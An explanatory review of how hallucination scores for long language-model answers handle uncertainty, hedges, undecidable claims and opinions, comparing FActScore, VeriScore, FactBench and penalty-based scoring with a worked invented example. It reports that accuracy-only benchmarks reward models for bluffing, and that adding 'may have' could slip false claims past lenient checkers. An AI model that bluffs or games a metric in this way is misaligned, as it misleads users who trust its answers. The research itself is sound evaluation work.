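# How model uncertainty should count in hallucination scores for responses that mix facts, errors and opinions

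## What a hallucination score measures and where uncertainty comes in

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers. A hallucination score measures them with a number. This number is easy to define for a short factual question, because the answer is right, wrong or missing, but harder to define for a long answer that mixes different kinds of statements. An answer about a museum, for example, may contain the right address, the wrong opening date, a guess marked as a guess, a detail that no website confirms and a remark that the place is charming. A response-level score combines all of these into one number, and it has to treat the model's uncertainty in some way, even if only by ignoring it.

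Most hallucination research has ignored uncertainty or conflated it with error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the gap suggests that researchers conflate the two out of habit.

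### From a response to a number

Most scores for long answers follow the procedure in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits the response into claims, checks each claim against evidence, and combines the verdicts.

A claim is a single statement that a checker can judge on its own. "The museum, a former customs house, opened in 1924" contains two. Another language model usually splits the response into claims. Min and colleagues split sentences into smaller pieces because, in biographies by ChatGPT, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports, keeps sentences whole because automatic splitting introduces errors, and it counts a sentence as contradictory if any detail is contradicted. Even before uncertainty is considered, a sentence with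 three supported details and one contradicted one therefore scores 75% if each detail is judged separately and zero if the sentence is judged whole.

The checker then looks for evidence on each claim and gives a verdict. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia and labelled relevant claims as supported or not supported. Later systems search the web and often add a third label. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VERIFY, a checker that refines its Google queries over five rounds and then labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. Other papers call the third label "insufficient" or "inconclusive". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the earlier extraction step to include only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove, since most real answers also contain other kinds of material.

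The simplest way to combine the verdicts is the share of claims that the evidence supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3% on this measure in 2023.

The procedure is still in use. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) calls it standard for long-form factuality, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. *EAVer* (2026) objects that these fixed pipelines check claims one at a time and repeat the same searches, and proposes a checker that groups related claims and reuses what it has found. That would make checking more efficient without changing what the final score means.

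*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods with the same three stages, but which use the model's own behaviour as evidence instead of outside sources. These methods sample several more answers to the same prompt, give each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how well those answers support it, and combine the claim scores into one score for the response.

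Scoring can discard uncertainty before any claim is checked. The extraction prompt in *LLMpedia* specifies claims free of opinion and hedging, so a sentence with "probably" in it is either checked without that word or not checked at all.

### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

Intrinsic uncertainty describes how inconsistently a model supports a claim when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim as one minus the share of sampled answers that contradict it. For example, if a model answers the same question twenty more times and eight of the new answers contradict a claim in the original, its intrinsic confidence in that claim is 12/20, or 0.60. This measures only how firmly the model favours the claim, so confidence can be high even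 when the model repeats the same falsehood in every answer.

Expressed uncertainty is doubt that the text puts into words, with a hedge ("probably"), a probability ("I am 70% sure") or "I don't know". Abstention is declining to answer or to make a particular claim. When a response does make a claim, Yona and colleagues use decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based on its wording alone. A flat statement has a decisiveness near 1.

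A model's stated and intrinsic confidence differ whenever it writes "1924" with no qualifier and "1931" on the next try. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models at least hedge consistently, so that "likely" always goes with the same level of intrinsic confidence, even if a human reader would guess a different level. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences containing each hedge, then measured how far that average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the mean error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's hedges mean on one kind of question would therefore be off by about a quarter of the scale, on average, on another.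 Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all corresponded to such similar confidence levels that the choice of word carried little information.

A checker's inability to decide is a separate kind of uncertainty, because it concerns the available evidence. In the *FActScore* study, the search-based assistant PerplexityAI claimed that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. The claim was labeled "not supported" because his Wikipedia page did not mention any donations. It may well be true, and the model may have stated it firmly. Saeed and Razniewski's results show that such cases can change a score substantially. They had gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up, then compared claims from the articles with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5%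 unsettled. The error rate for these claims is about 32% if the unsettled ones count as errors and 1.2% if they count as correct.

Finally, a claim may be subjective, with no fact to make it right or wrong. PerplexityAI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman repeated a critic's praise that his achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'. The annotators marked this "not supported" too, though no encyclopedia could have settled it. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by cause and found that five were subjective in this way. Other claims are partly factual and partly subjective. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Both bandwidths are on record, but judging the claim also requires deciding what counts as small.

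Low intrinsic confidence is decent evidence of ignorance when a question has one right answer, but much poorer evidence when the question is open or ambiguous. Asked to name a desert animal, a model that knows all about deserts may answer "camel" one time and "fennec fox" the next. Repeated sampling registers this as low confidence, although the model isn't missing any knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set had a version with one right answer, a version with several, and a version too vague to answer without asking for clarification. The study ran 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models and scored each method by how much the remaining answers improved when the least confident ones were discarded. A score of 1 is the best possible result, and 0 is no better than discarding answers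 at random. The strongest method on single-answer questions scored 0.644 on them and 0.392 on questions with several valid answers, and the other 15 methods also did worse on the second kind.

The word "confident" is ambiguous in the same way. Some researchers use it to mean high intrinsic confidence. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. In their sense, a confident error is a false claim stated without any sign of doubt, no matter how much the model's answers would vary if it were sampled again.

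### An invented response with eight claims

The table below lists claims from an answer to the question "What can you tell me about the Ostermere Clock Museum?" The museum, the answer and the values are all invented. The values cover the combinations that cause disagreement. Decisiveness is *d* and intrinsic confidence is *p*.

| Claim | Wording in the response | Status | Stated | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
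| c1 | The Ostermere Clock Museum stands on the town's harbour front. | True | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| c2 | It opened to the public in 1924. | True | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| c3 | Its founder was probably the watchmaker Edith Lowen. | True | With a hedge | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| c4 | The building was once a customs house. | False | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| c5 | It may have closed for repairs in the 1950s, but I am not at all sure. | False | With a hedge | 0.4 | 0.40 |
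| c6 | The collection holds 4,300 clocks. | False | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| c7 | Lowen's workbench came from her father's shop. | Checkable, but no evidence found | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| c8 | It is the most charming small museum on the coast. | Opinion | Flatly | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Suppose the checker is reliable, so that it marks c1 to c3 as supported, c4 to c6 as rejected and c7 as undecidable. For c8, *p* is only a rate of agreement, not the probability that the museum is charming. Half of the resampled answers praise the museum differently or not at all.

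Claims c4 and c6 are both specific, false and stated without hedging, so a reader cannot tell that the model is more confident in one than the other. Resampling shows the difference, because the model repeats the customs house in c4 nearly every time but keeps changing the number of clocks in c6. In c3 and c5 the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. In c6 the wording and the confidence differ by 0.7.

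### Calibration and discrimination

Any confidence signal, whether it comes from resampling or from the wording, can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if confidence matches how often claims are true, so that 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. It discriminates well if it ranks true claims above false ones.

Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so the user learns how often it errs but not which answers to check. A signal can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated, for example if it gives 0.51 to every true claim and 0.50 to every false one.

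A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The museum answer has three true and three false claims that the checker could settle, so there are nine pairs to compare. Intrinsic confidence is higher for the true claim in seven of them, for an AUROC of 0.78; the two failures both involve the customs house. Decisiveness has an AUROC of only 0.56, because the answer states most of its claims, true or false, in equally flat terms. These claims are made up, so the scores only illustrate the calculation, which is the same for a large set of real claims.

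### Four views, and what two of them leave out

Researchers have proposed four main ways of dealing with all this in a score:

- Score the claims against evidence and leave the model's uncertainty out, as *FActScore* and its successors do.
- Reward the model for admitting uncertainty and penalise it for errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose.
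- Count only the errors that the response states with confidence, as both Yona and colleagues and Kim and colleagues would have it.
- Use the model's own uncertainty as the score, with no outside evidence, as in the methods that Bouchard and colleagues compare.

Two false claims in the museum answer, c4 and c5, show how these views differ. A score based only on evidence treats the claims about the customs house and the repairs alike. A rule that counts only confident errors includes the customs house claim but not the hedged one about repairs. A score based on intrinsic confidence treats the repairs claim as suspect but rates the customs house claim the second safest in the answer.

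Two leading proposals were not designed for an answer of this kind. Kalai and colleagues say that responses with multiple vague claims make hallucination hard to define, and they "side-step" the problem by analysing an abstract set of errors. In their theory, a plausible text counts as a single error whether it contains one falsehood or three. Yona and colleagues confine themselves to short factual questions with clear answers and set aside long-form generation, genuine ambiguity and contested claims, although they suggest that a longer answer could hedge a single date or line of code. Anyone applying either proposal to the museum answer must first decide, for instance, whether the hedge in c5 amounts to abstaining and whether c7 and c8 should count at all.

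## Score claims against evidence and leave the model's uncertainty out

One reason to ignore the model's uncertainty is that a false claim misleads readers however confident the model is. If a model wrongly says that the Ostermere museum used to be a customs house, a reader who repeats this to friends will be wrong too. An evidence-based score counts the claim as an error because it is false.

Such a score is also practical because it requires only the text of the response and the evidence. It therefore works for responses from commercial models that don't expose their internal probabilities, models their developers have withdrawn, and people. Anyone who doubts a verdict can check the claim against the evidence, whereas checking an estimate of intrinsic confidence requires fresh samples from the same model.

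*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) took biographies by ten models that Min and colleagues had made public and rescored them with open models instead of closed ones. Olmo split the text into claims, and Gemma checked them. The ten models ranked in the same order as in the original pipeline with ChatGPT as the checker, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.99. But the scores themselves changed a great deal, with GPT-4's biographies falling from 73.1% to 50.1%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a similar spread when they ran four pipelines on GPT-4o's answers to the Hard tier of their FactBench prompts and got scores between 57% and 87%. These scores can therefore be used to compare models if the same checker judges all of them, but a percentage means little unless the checker is named.

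### FActScore and its three assumptions

To check a claim, FActScore's original software retrieves the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?" It uses whichever of the two words comes first in the model's reply as the verdict. The score is the share of claims judged true, and the average excludes responses that decline to answer.

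Lage and Ostermann set out three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because that pairing seemed to meet these conditions.

Other kinds of answers meet them less well. Song and colleagues gave three annotators the same 50 claims, drawn from tasks that ranged from biographies to history questions, along with the same search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, so almost a fifth were open to some debate. But only 7 of the 320 claims in the full sample had search results that both supported and contradicted some part of them.

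Giving every claim equal weight is harder to defend, because a statement counts for more when the extractor splits it into more claims. Song and colleagues give an example in which an extractor produced four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a Napoleonic museum, that one mistake would count against the response three times.

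The score for the invented museum answer depends on which claims the formula counts, even when the response and the evidence stay the same. If all eight count, the score is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the remark that the museum is charming lowers it as much as the claim about the customs house does. Dropping this opinion (c8) gives 3/7, or 43%. Also dropping the claim about the workbench (c7) gives 3/6, or 50%, on the grounds that the checker found no evidence either way.

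### SAFE, VeriScore and current practice

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "his film", discards those irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google Search.

Song and colleagues objected that SAFE extracts everything, including opinions and personal anecdotes, and that its relevance check discards claims that could have been verified. Their metric, VeriScore, selects verifiable claims during extraction. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so that it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then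 uses each claim as a search query and checks it against up to ten results.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but two choices in the study's design make this result less decisive. Song and colleagues asked the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what they had designed VeriScore to produce. To save time and cost, they also left out SAFE's relevance check, the only step in which SAFE discards claims.

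VeriScore also includes a measure of quantity from SAFE, so that a model can't get a top score with one safe sentence. Precision *P* is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. Recall *R* is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is the median number of claims per response across all the tested models in that domain. The score for a response is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The museum answer has a precision of 3/7, because VeriScore ignores c8 but counts c7 as unsupported. If *K* were 6, recall would be 3/6 and the score 0.46.

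The treatment of c7 follows from VeriScore's decision to use one label, "unsupported", both for claims that the search results contradict and for claims on which they are inconclusive. In the sample of 320 claims, annotators found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive on the other 42%. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups because contradictions were so rare. Of the 144 claims that would count as unsupported under this rule, the evidence contradicted 9. Most of the others were too general to check, such as a claim about an unnamed "systematic review", or connected facts in a way that no search result confirmed. A score built on this label mainly measures how much of a response a search engine can confirm, which is useful but very different from the rate of false statements.

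Research papers from 2026 still use these metrics and still group inconclusive claims with contradictory ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods for making models more factual, presents VeriScore as fixing the faults of FActScore and SAFE. *DeepFact* uses VeriScore, SAFE and two other checkers as established baselines. It first labels contradictory and inconclusive claims separately but combines them as "unsupported" for the final evaluation. *FBS* (2026), a paper on the architecture of language models, measures factuality with FActScore's formula and lets the checker answer "unclear", but an unclear claim gets no credit, just like an unsupported one.

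### What happens to a hedged claim

The argument from the reader justifies ignoring the model's intrinsic confidence, which no reader can see, but not its wording. A visitor who reads that the museum "may have closed for repairs in the 1950s, but I am not at all sure" has good reason to check the claim before repeating it, while the sentence about the customs house gives no such warning. The extraction step determines whether an evidence-based score reflects this difference.

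Suppose a biography says that an actor was "possibly born in 1961", but he was born in 1963. If the extractor writes "born in 1961", the checker rejects the claim, and the response is penalized as much as if it had stated the wrong year without hedging. If the extractor keeps "possibly", the checker has to judge a much weaker claim, and it isn't clear what evidence would refute it. The extractor may also skip the sentence as too tentative to check.

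Published extraction prompts differ in how they handle hedges. In the prompt from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a paper on training models to hallucinate less, the extractor is to take "the factual association" from statements with "may be", "might be" or "could be", if it is traceable to sources such as documentation or community consensus. This appears to turn "possibly born in 1961" into "born in 1961". But the prompt also requires claims exactly as stated, so a language model following it could keep or drop the hedge. If the extractor drops the hedge and developers train a model on the resulting score, hedging a doubtful claim does not improve that model's score.

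*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach and requires its extractor to copy each claim as written, without fixing, rephrasing or interpreting it. This rule is meant to stop the extractor from correcting mistakes, but it should also preserve hedges. Saeed and Razniewski's prompt, by contrast, excludes hedged claims.

FactBench's prompt has no rule for hedges. It sorts the pieces of a response into types, and only those labelled as facts or claims go to the checker. Another type covers disclaimers and statements about the responder. In c5, the extractor could plausibly file "I am not at all sure" under that type and pass on only "it may have closed for repairs in the 1950s", which sounds much more confident than the original.

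Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose that an extracted claim, read alone, should be true under exactly the same conditions as it was in the response. This principle would rule out extracting "born in 1961" from "possibly born in 1961". But they developed it for a different problem, where an extracted claim no longer makes clear which of several people with the same name it is about, and their experiments deal with names and added detail.

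The manual checks of extraction quality don't show how often extractors drop hedges. Bouchard and colleagues found 409 of 410 claims extracted from 15 responses faithful to the response. They asked whether each claim was factually correct relative to the response, whether it made sense alone, and whether the extractor had missed any claims. An annotator could reasonably pass "Edith Lowen founded the museum" as a version of "its founder was probably Edith Lowen", so the 99.8% figure can't show that hedges survive. The raters who compared VeriScore with SAFE were looking for unverifiable content rather than lost hedges.

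In the museum answer, the choice affects the two hedged claims, c3 and c5. The table leaves out the opinion and counts undecidable claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

| Treatment of hedges | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor removes them | c1, c2, c3 out of seven | 3/7 = 43% |
| The extractor skips hedged claims | c1, c2 out of five | 2/5 = 40% |
| The extractor keeps them, and the checker accepts that the museum "may have closed" | c1, c2, c3, c5 out of seven | 4/7 = 57% |
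| The extractor keeps them, and the checker can't decide about c5 | c1, c2, c3 out of seven | 3/7 = 43% |

Skipping hedged claims gives the lowest score here, because it discards a correct guess along with a wrong one. Keeping the hedge gives the highest score if the checker is lenient, but then a model could get any false claim past the checker by adding "may have". A pipeline could avoid both problems by storing the fact and the hedge separately. Liu and Cohan already use a prompt that extracts hedging phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and leaves out the sentence's factual content.

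### FactBench: a score for claims the checker can't decide

FactBench keeps the model's uncertainty out of its score but admits the checker's. For a response, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues define the hallucination score as

*H* = (unsupported claims + *α* × undecidable claims) / √(verifiable claims), with *α* = 0.5.

An undecidable claim receives half the penalty of an unsupported one. The paper gives three reasons why it might deserve a smaller penalty: the claim may be accurate but lack context or rest on outdated information, current web searches may fail to confirm it, or it may combine known facts in a plausible way that no source confirms.

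The weight comes from a manual check. Two annotators reviewed 570 claims that VERIFY, FactBench's checking pipeline, had marked undecidable in 100 responses by four models. They agreed on 85.5% of the claims and found that, on average across the models, 57% were factual and 43% were not. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose 0.5 as a round figure close to this split. On this reading, *α* is the probability that an undecidable claim is wrong, and the numerator is an estimate of the number of errors in the response.

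That probability was 31.6% for GPT-4o and 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, so a single weight of 0.5 is about right for Llama and too harsh on GPT-4o. It would probably also vary with the search engine, since a better one would settle the easy cases and change which claims remain undecidable. The 43% figure is still a reason to reject both of the simpler rules. Counting every undecidable claim as an error would be wrong more often than not, and ignoring such claims would miss many real mistakes.

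The formula divides by the square root of the number of verifiable claims so that errors in long responses keep more of their weight. Under an ordinary error rate, a response with five false claims among a hundred true ones scores well. The square root grows more slowly than the number of claims, so the true claims dilute the errors less. If *e* is the weighted error rate, meaning the numerator divided by the number of verifiable claims, then *H* = *e* × √(verifiable claims).

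Excluding the opinion, the museum answer has seven verifiable claims. Three are unsupported and one is undecidable, so *H* = 3.5/√7 = 1.32, and the weighted error rate is 0.5. A response twice as long with the same mixture would have 14 claims, of which six are unsupported and two undecidable. Its error rate would still be 0.5, but *H* would be 7/√14 = 1.87. Doubling the length at a constant error rate multiplies *H* by √2, or about 1.41. A response with 28 claims would have to halve its error rate, to 0.25, to get back to 1.32.

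Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. A reader of the longer response meets twice as many false claims. A plain count of errors would double, while an error rate would stay the same. Using the square root gives a result between the two, but so would any other power between 0 and 1, and the stated aim of balancing responses of different lengths isn't a reason to choose the square root over the others. *H* also has no fixed maximum. A response in which every claim is unsupported scores 2 if it has four claims and 10 if it has a hundred.

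Fatahi Bayat and colleagues designed *H* mainly to select prompts. They started with about 4,200 useful prompts from real conversations, scored the responses, and kept the thousand highest-scoring prompts in three tiers of difficulty. All else being equal, this would favour prompts that draw long answers. They used FActScore's formula instead to compare models in their main results.

Their leaderboard includes both measures, and the choice between them can change the ranking. On the Hard prompts, Mistral Large 2 had slightly better precision than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75.2% against 75.0%) but a slightly worse *H* (0.67 against 0.65). Either the half weight for undecidable claims or the effect of length could cause such a reversal. The gaps are small and the models date from 2024, but two models this close can't be ranked without first choosing a formula.

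The score also depends on keeping opinions out. FactBench sends the checker both objective facts and "potentially subjective" claims, and its prompt gives "reputable pharmaceutical company" as an example of the latter. The remark that the museum is the most charming on the coast could easily pass the same filter. If the checker then marked it undecidable, *H* would rise to 4/√8 = 1.41. If the extractor kept the hedged wording of c5 and the checker marked that claim undecidable rather than unsupported, *H* without the opinion would fall from 1.32 to 1.13.

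### How well VERIFY agreed with people

To test VERIFY, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 160 responses from four models answering the same 40 prompts, and split them into 4,467 units. Two annotators judged each unit and agreed on 85.9% of the factuality labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57. This is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' disagreement limits how closely any automatic checker could match these labels.

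For whole responses, VERIFY's results correlated better with the human labels than those of FActScore, SAFE and a fourth pipeline, Factcheck-GPT. For single claims, Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate. When its search finds nothing, Factcheck-GPT falls back on the underlying language model's internal knowledge, whereas VERIFY marks the claim undecidable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that marking such claims undecidable makes VERIFY more trustworthy, particularly for information too new to be in a model's training data.

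VERIFY ran on Llama 3 70B and its rivals on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of its advantage may come from the underlying model. The annotators also had only two labels, "Factual" and "Other", and "Other" covered both claims that the evidence refuted and claims that nobody could settle. The study can therefore show only that VERIFY separates supported claims from the rest about as people do, not that it correctly distinguishes unsupported claims from undecidable ones. That distinction affects the score because *H* gives unsupported claims twice the weight of undecidable ones.

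### Partial credit elsewhere

Other evaluations have scored undecided verdicts differently. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) studied how well models answer questions when some of the retrieved text and images are misleading. A language model judged each answer as a whole and gave it 1 point if the trusted evidence supported it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.25 if the verdict was "uncertain" and 0 if the answer was unsupported. In a separate audit of individual claims from 25 of the questions, a claim judged uncertain got 0. The main text gives no reason for either value.

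In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 0.5 for uncertainty, but they score a hallucination detector rather than a response. They show a model a passage, or a record of an AI agent's actions, and ask whether it contains a hallucination. A correct verdict earns 1, an incorrect one 0, and "uncertain" 0.5, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is better than a wrong guess but less valuable than a right answer.

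The table applies each value to c7, the claim about the workbench, and leaves out the opinion. For FactBench, the credit is one minus *α*, and the last column omits FactBench's square root.

| Credit for c7 | Where the value comes from | What it assumes about an undecided case | Museum answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Song and colleagues; *FBS*; Eletter and colleagues, for claims | It is as bad as a false claim | 3/7 = 0.43 |
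| 0.25 | Eletter and colleagues, for whole answers | It is worth a quarter of a supported answer | 3.25/7 = 0.46 |
| 0.5 | Fatahi Bayat and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues, for detectors | It is halfway between right and wrong | 3.5/7 = 0.50 |

Only FactBench bases its value on a count of how often undecided claims turned out to be true. The values also change what a model gains by expressing doubt. When there are two possible verdicts, a detector's best guess is right at least half the time by its own estimate, so by that estimate guessing never lowers its expected score under Qiu and colleagues' rule.

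Their results on 500 fabricated English passages about invented people, places and events show the effect of the half-credit rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the passages as factual. It correctly called 6.8% of them hallucinated and answered "uncertain" for the other 93.2%, so the rule gave it a recall of only 53.4%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had a recall of 95.9%, although the published rates imply that it accepted 15 of the fabrications as factual. On passages about real subjects, some accurate and some altered, Qwen3-8B was right only 53.75% of the time, barely better than chance.

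## Reward admitted uncertainty and penalise errors

Tests of short factual questions usually report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that this scoring encourages models to guess. They propose deducting points for errors, so that saying "I don't know" sometimes scores better than guessing.

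### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If answers are scored on accuracy, a model whose best answer has a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance is above zero, so the best policy is never to abstain. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because some searches fail and leave the model with the same choice.

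A comparison of two OpenAI models by Kalai and colleagues shows how this affects a ranking. They ran both models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
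| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When prompted with only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini overtakes it in accuracy when told to guess. GPT-5-mini then answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the added guesses was right. Its earlier abstentions were mostly good decisions, but scoring by accuracy had penalised them.

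Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards or have their own. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, an admission of ignorance would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that another hallucination benchmark would help while the main ones still reward bluffing.

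Kalai and colleagues also explain why the guesses are so often wrong. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and they prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. The classifier is tested on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. If the model is roughly calibrated and errors far outnumber valid statements, it must generate errors at a rate of at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are hard because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern to learn. Under simplified assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly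 pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to prefer a model that does.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This beats the zero for abstaining when

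*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*.

With no penalty, the threshold *t* is 0 and the rule is ordinary accuracy. Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

The same rule can be written to reward abstention, with scores of 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* recovers the first version. At any single threshold, the two versions recommend the same decisions and rank models identically, but their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over thresholds.

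Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" of +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each incorrect one, which is the rule with *L* = 1. Kalai and colleagues accept this as an improvement on accuracy but object that its 50% threshold doesn't suit every use. A made-up capacity limit for a lift could do much more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

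Their addition is to state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. Without it, a model that is 60% sure has no way to know whether answering is the right decision, because it is right at *L* = 1 and wrong at *L* = 3. With it, one model can be best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the journal article, call this adjustment behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

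### The SimpleQA experiment

To test whether stating the penalty changes which models and methods score well, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. (The README for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They compared each model's plain answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

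They collected answers to the bare questions once and rescored them at each penalty. For the stated version, they asked every question again with the rule for *L* = 0, 1, 3 or 9 attached. These are the mean scores at the two lower penalties:

| Model | Safeguard | Unstated, *L* = 0 | Unstated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
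| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The gap between the two unstated columns is the error rate. The safeguard cuts this rate from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. The safeguard also lowers accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it for all four models. With the rule stated, the safeguard improves the score in every case, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

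Some of that result comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it. In the second column, where the models weren't told about a penalty, the safeguard already helps all four models. Stating the rule turns the safeguard from a loss into a gain only when the penalty is zero, and there Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard. Since abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The claim that the safeguard helps at every stated penalty therefore covers two different procedures.

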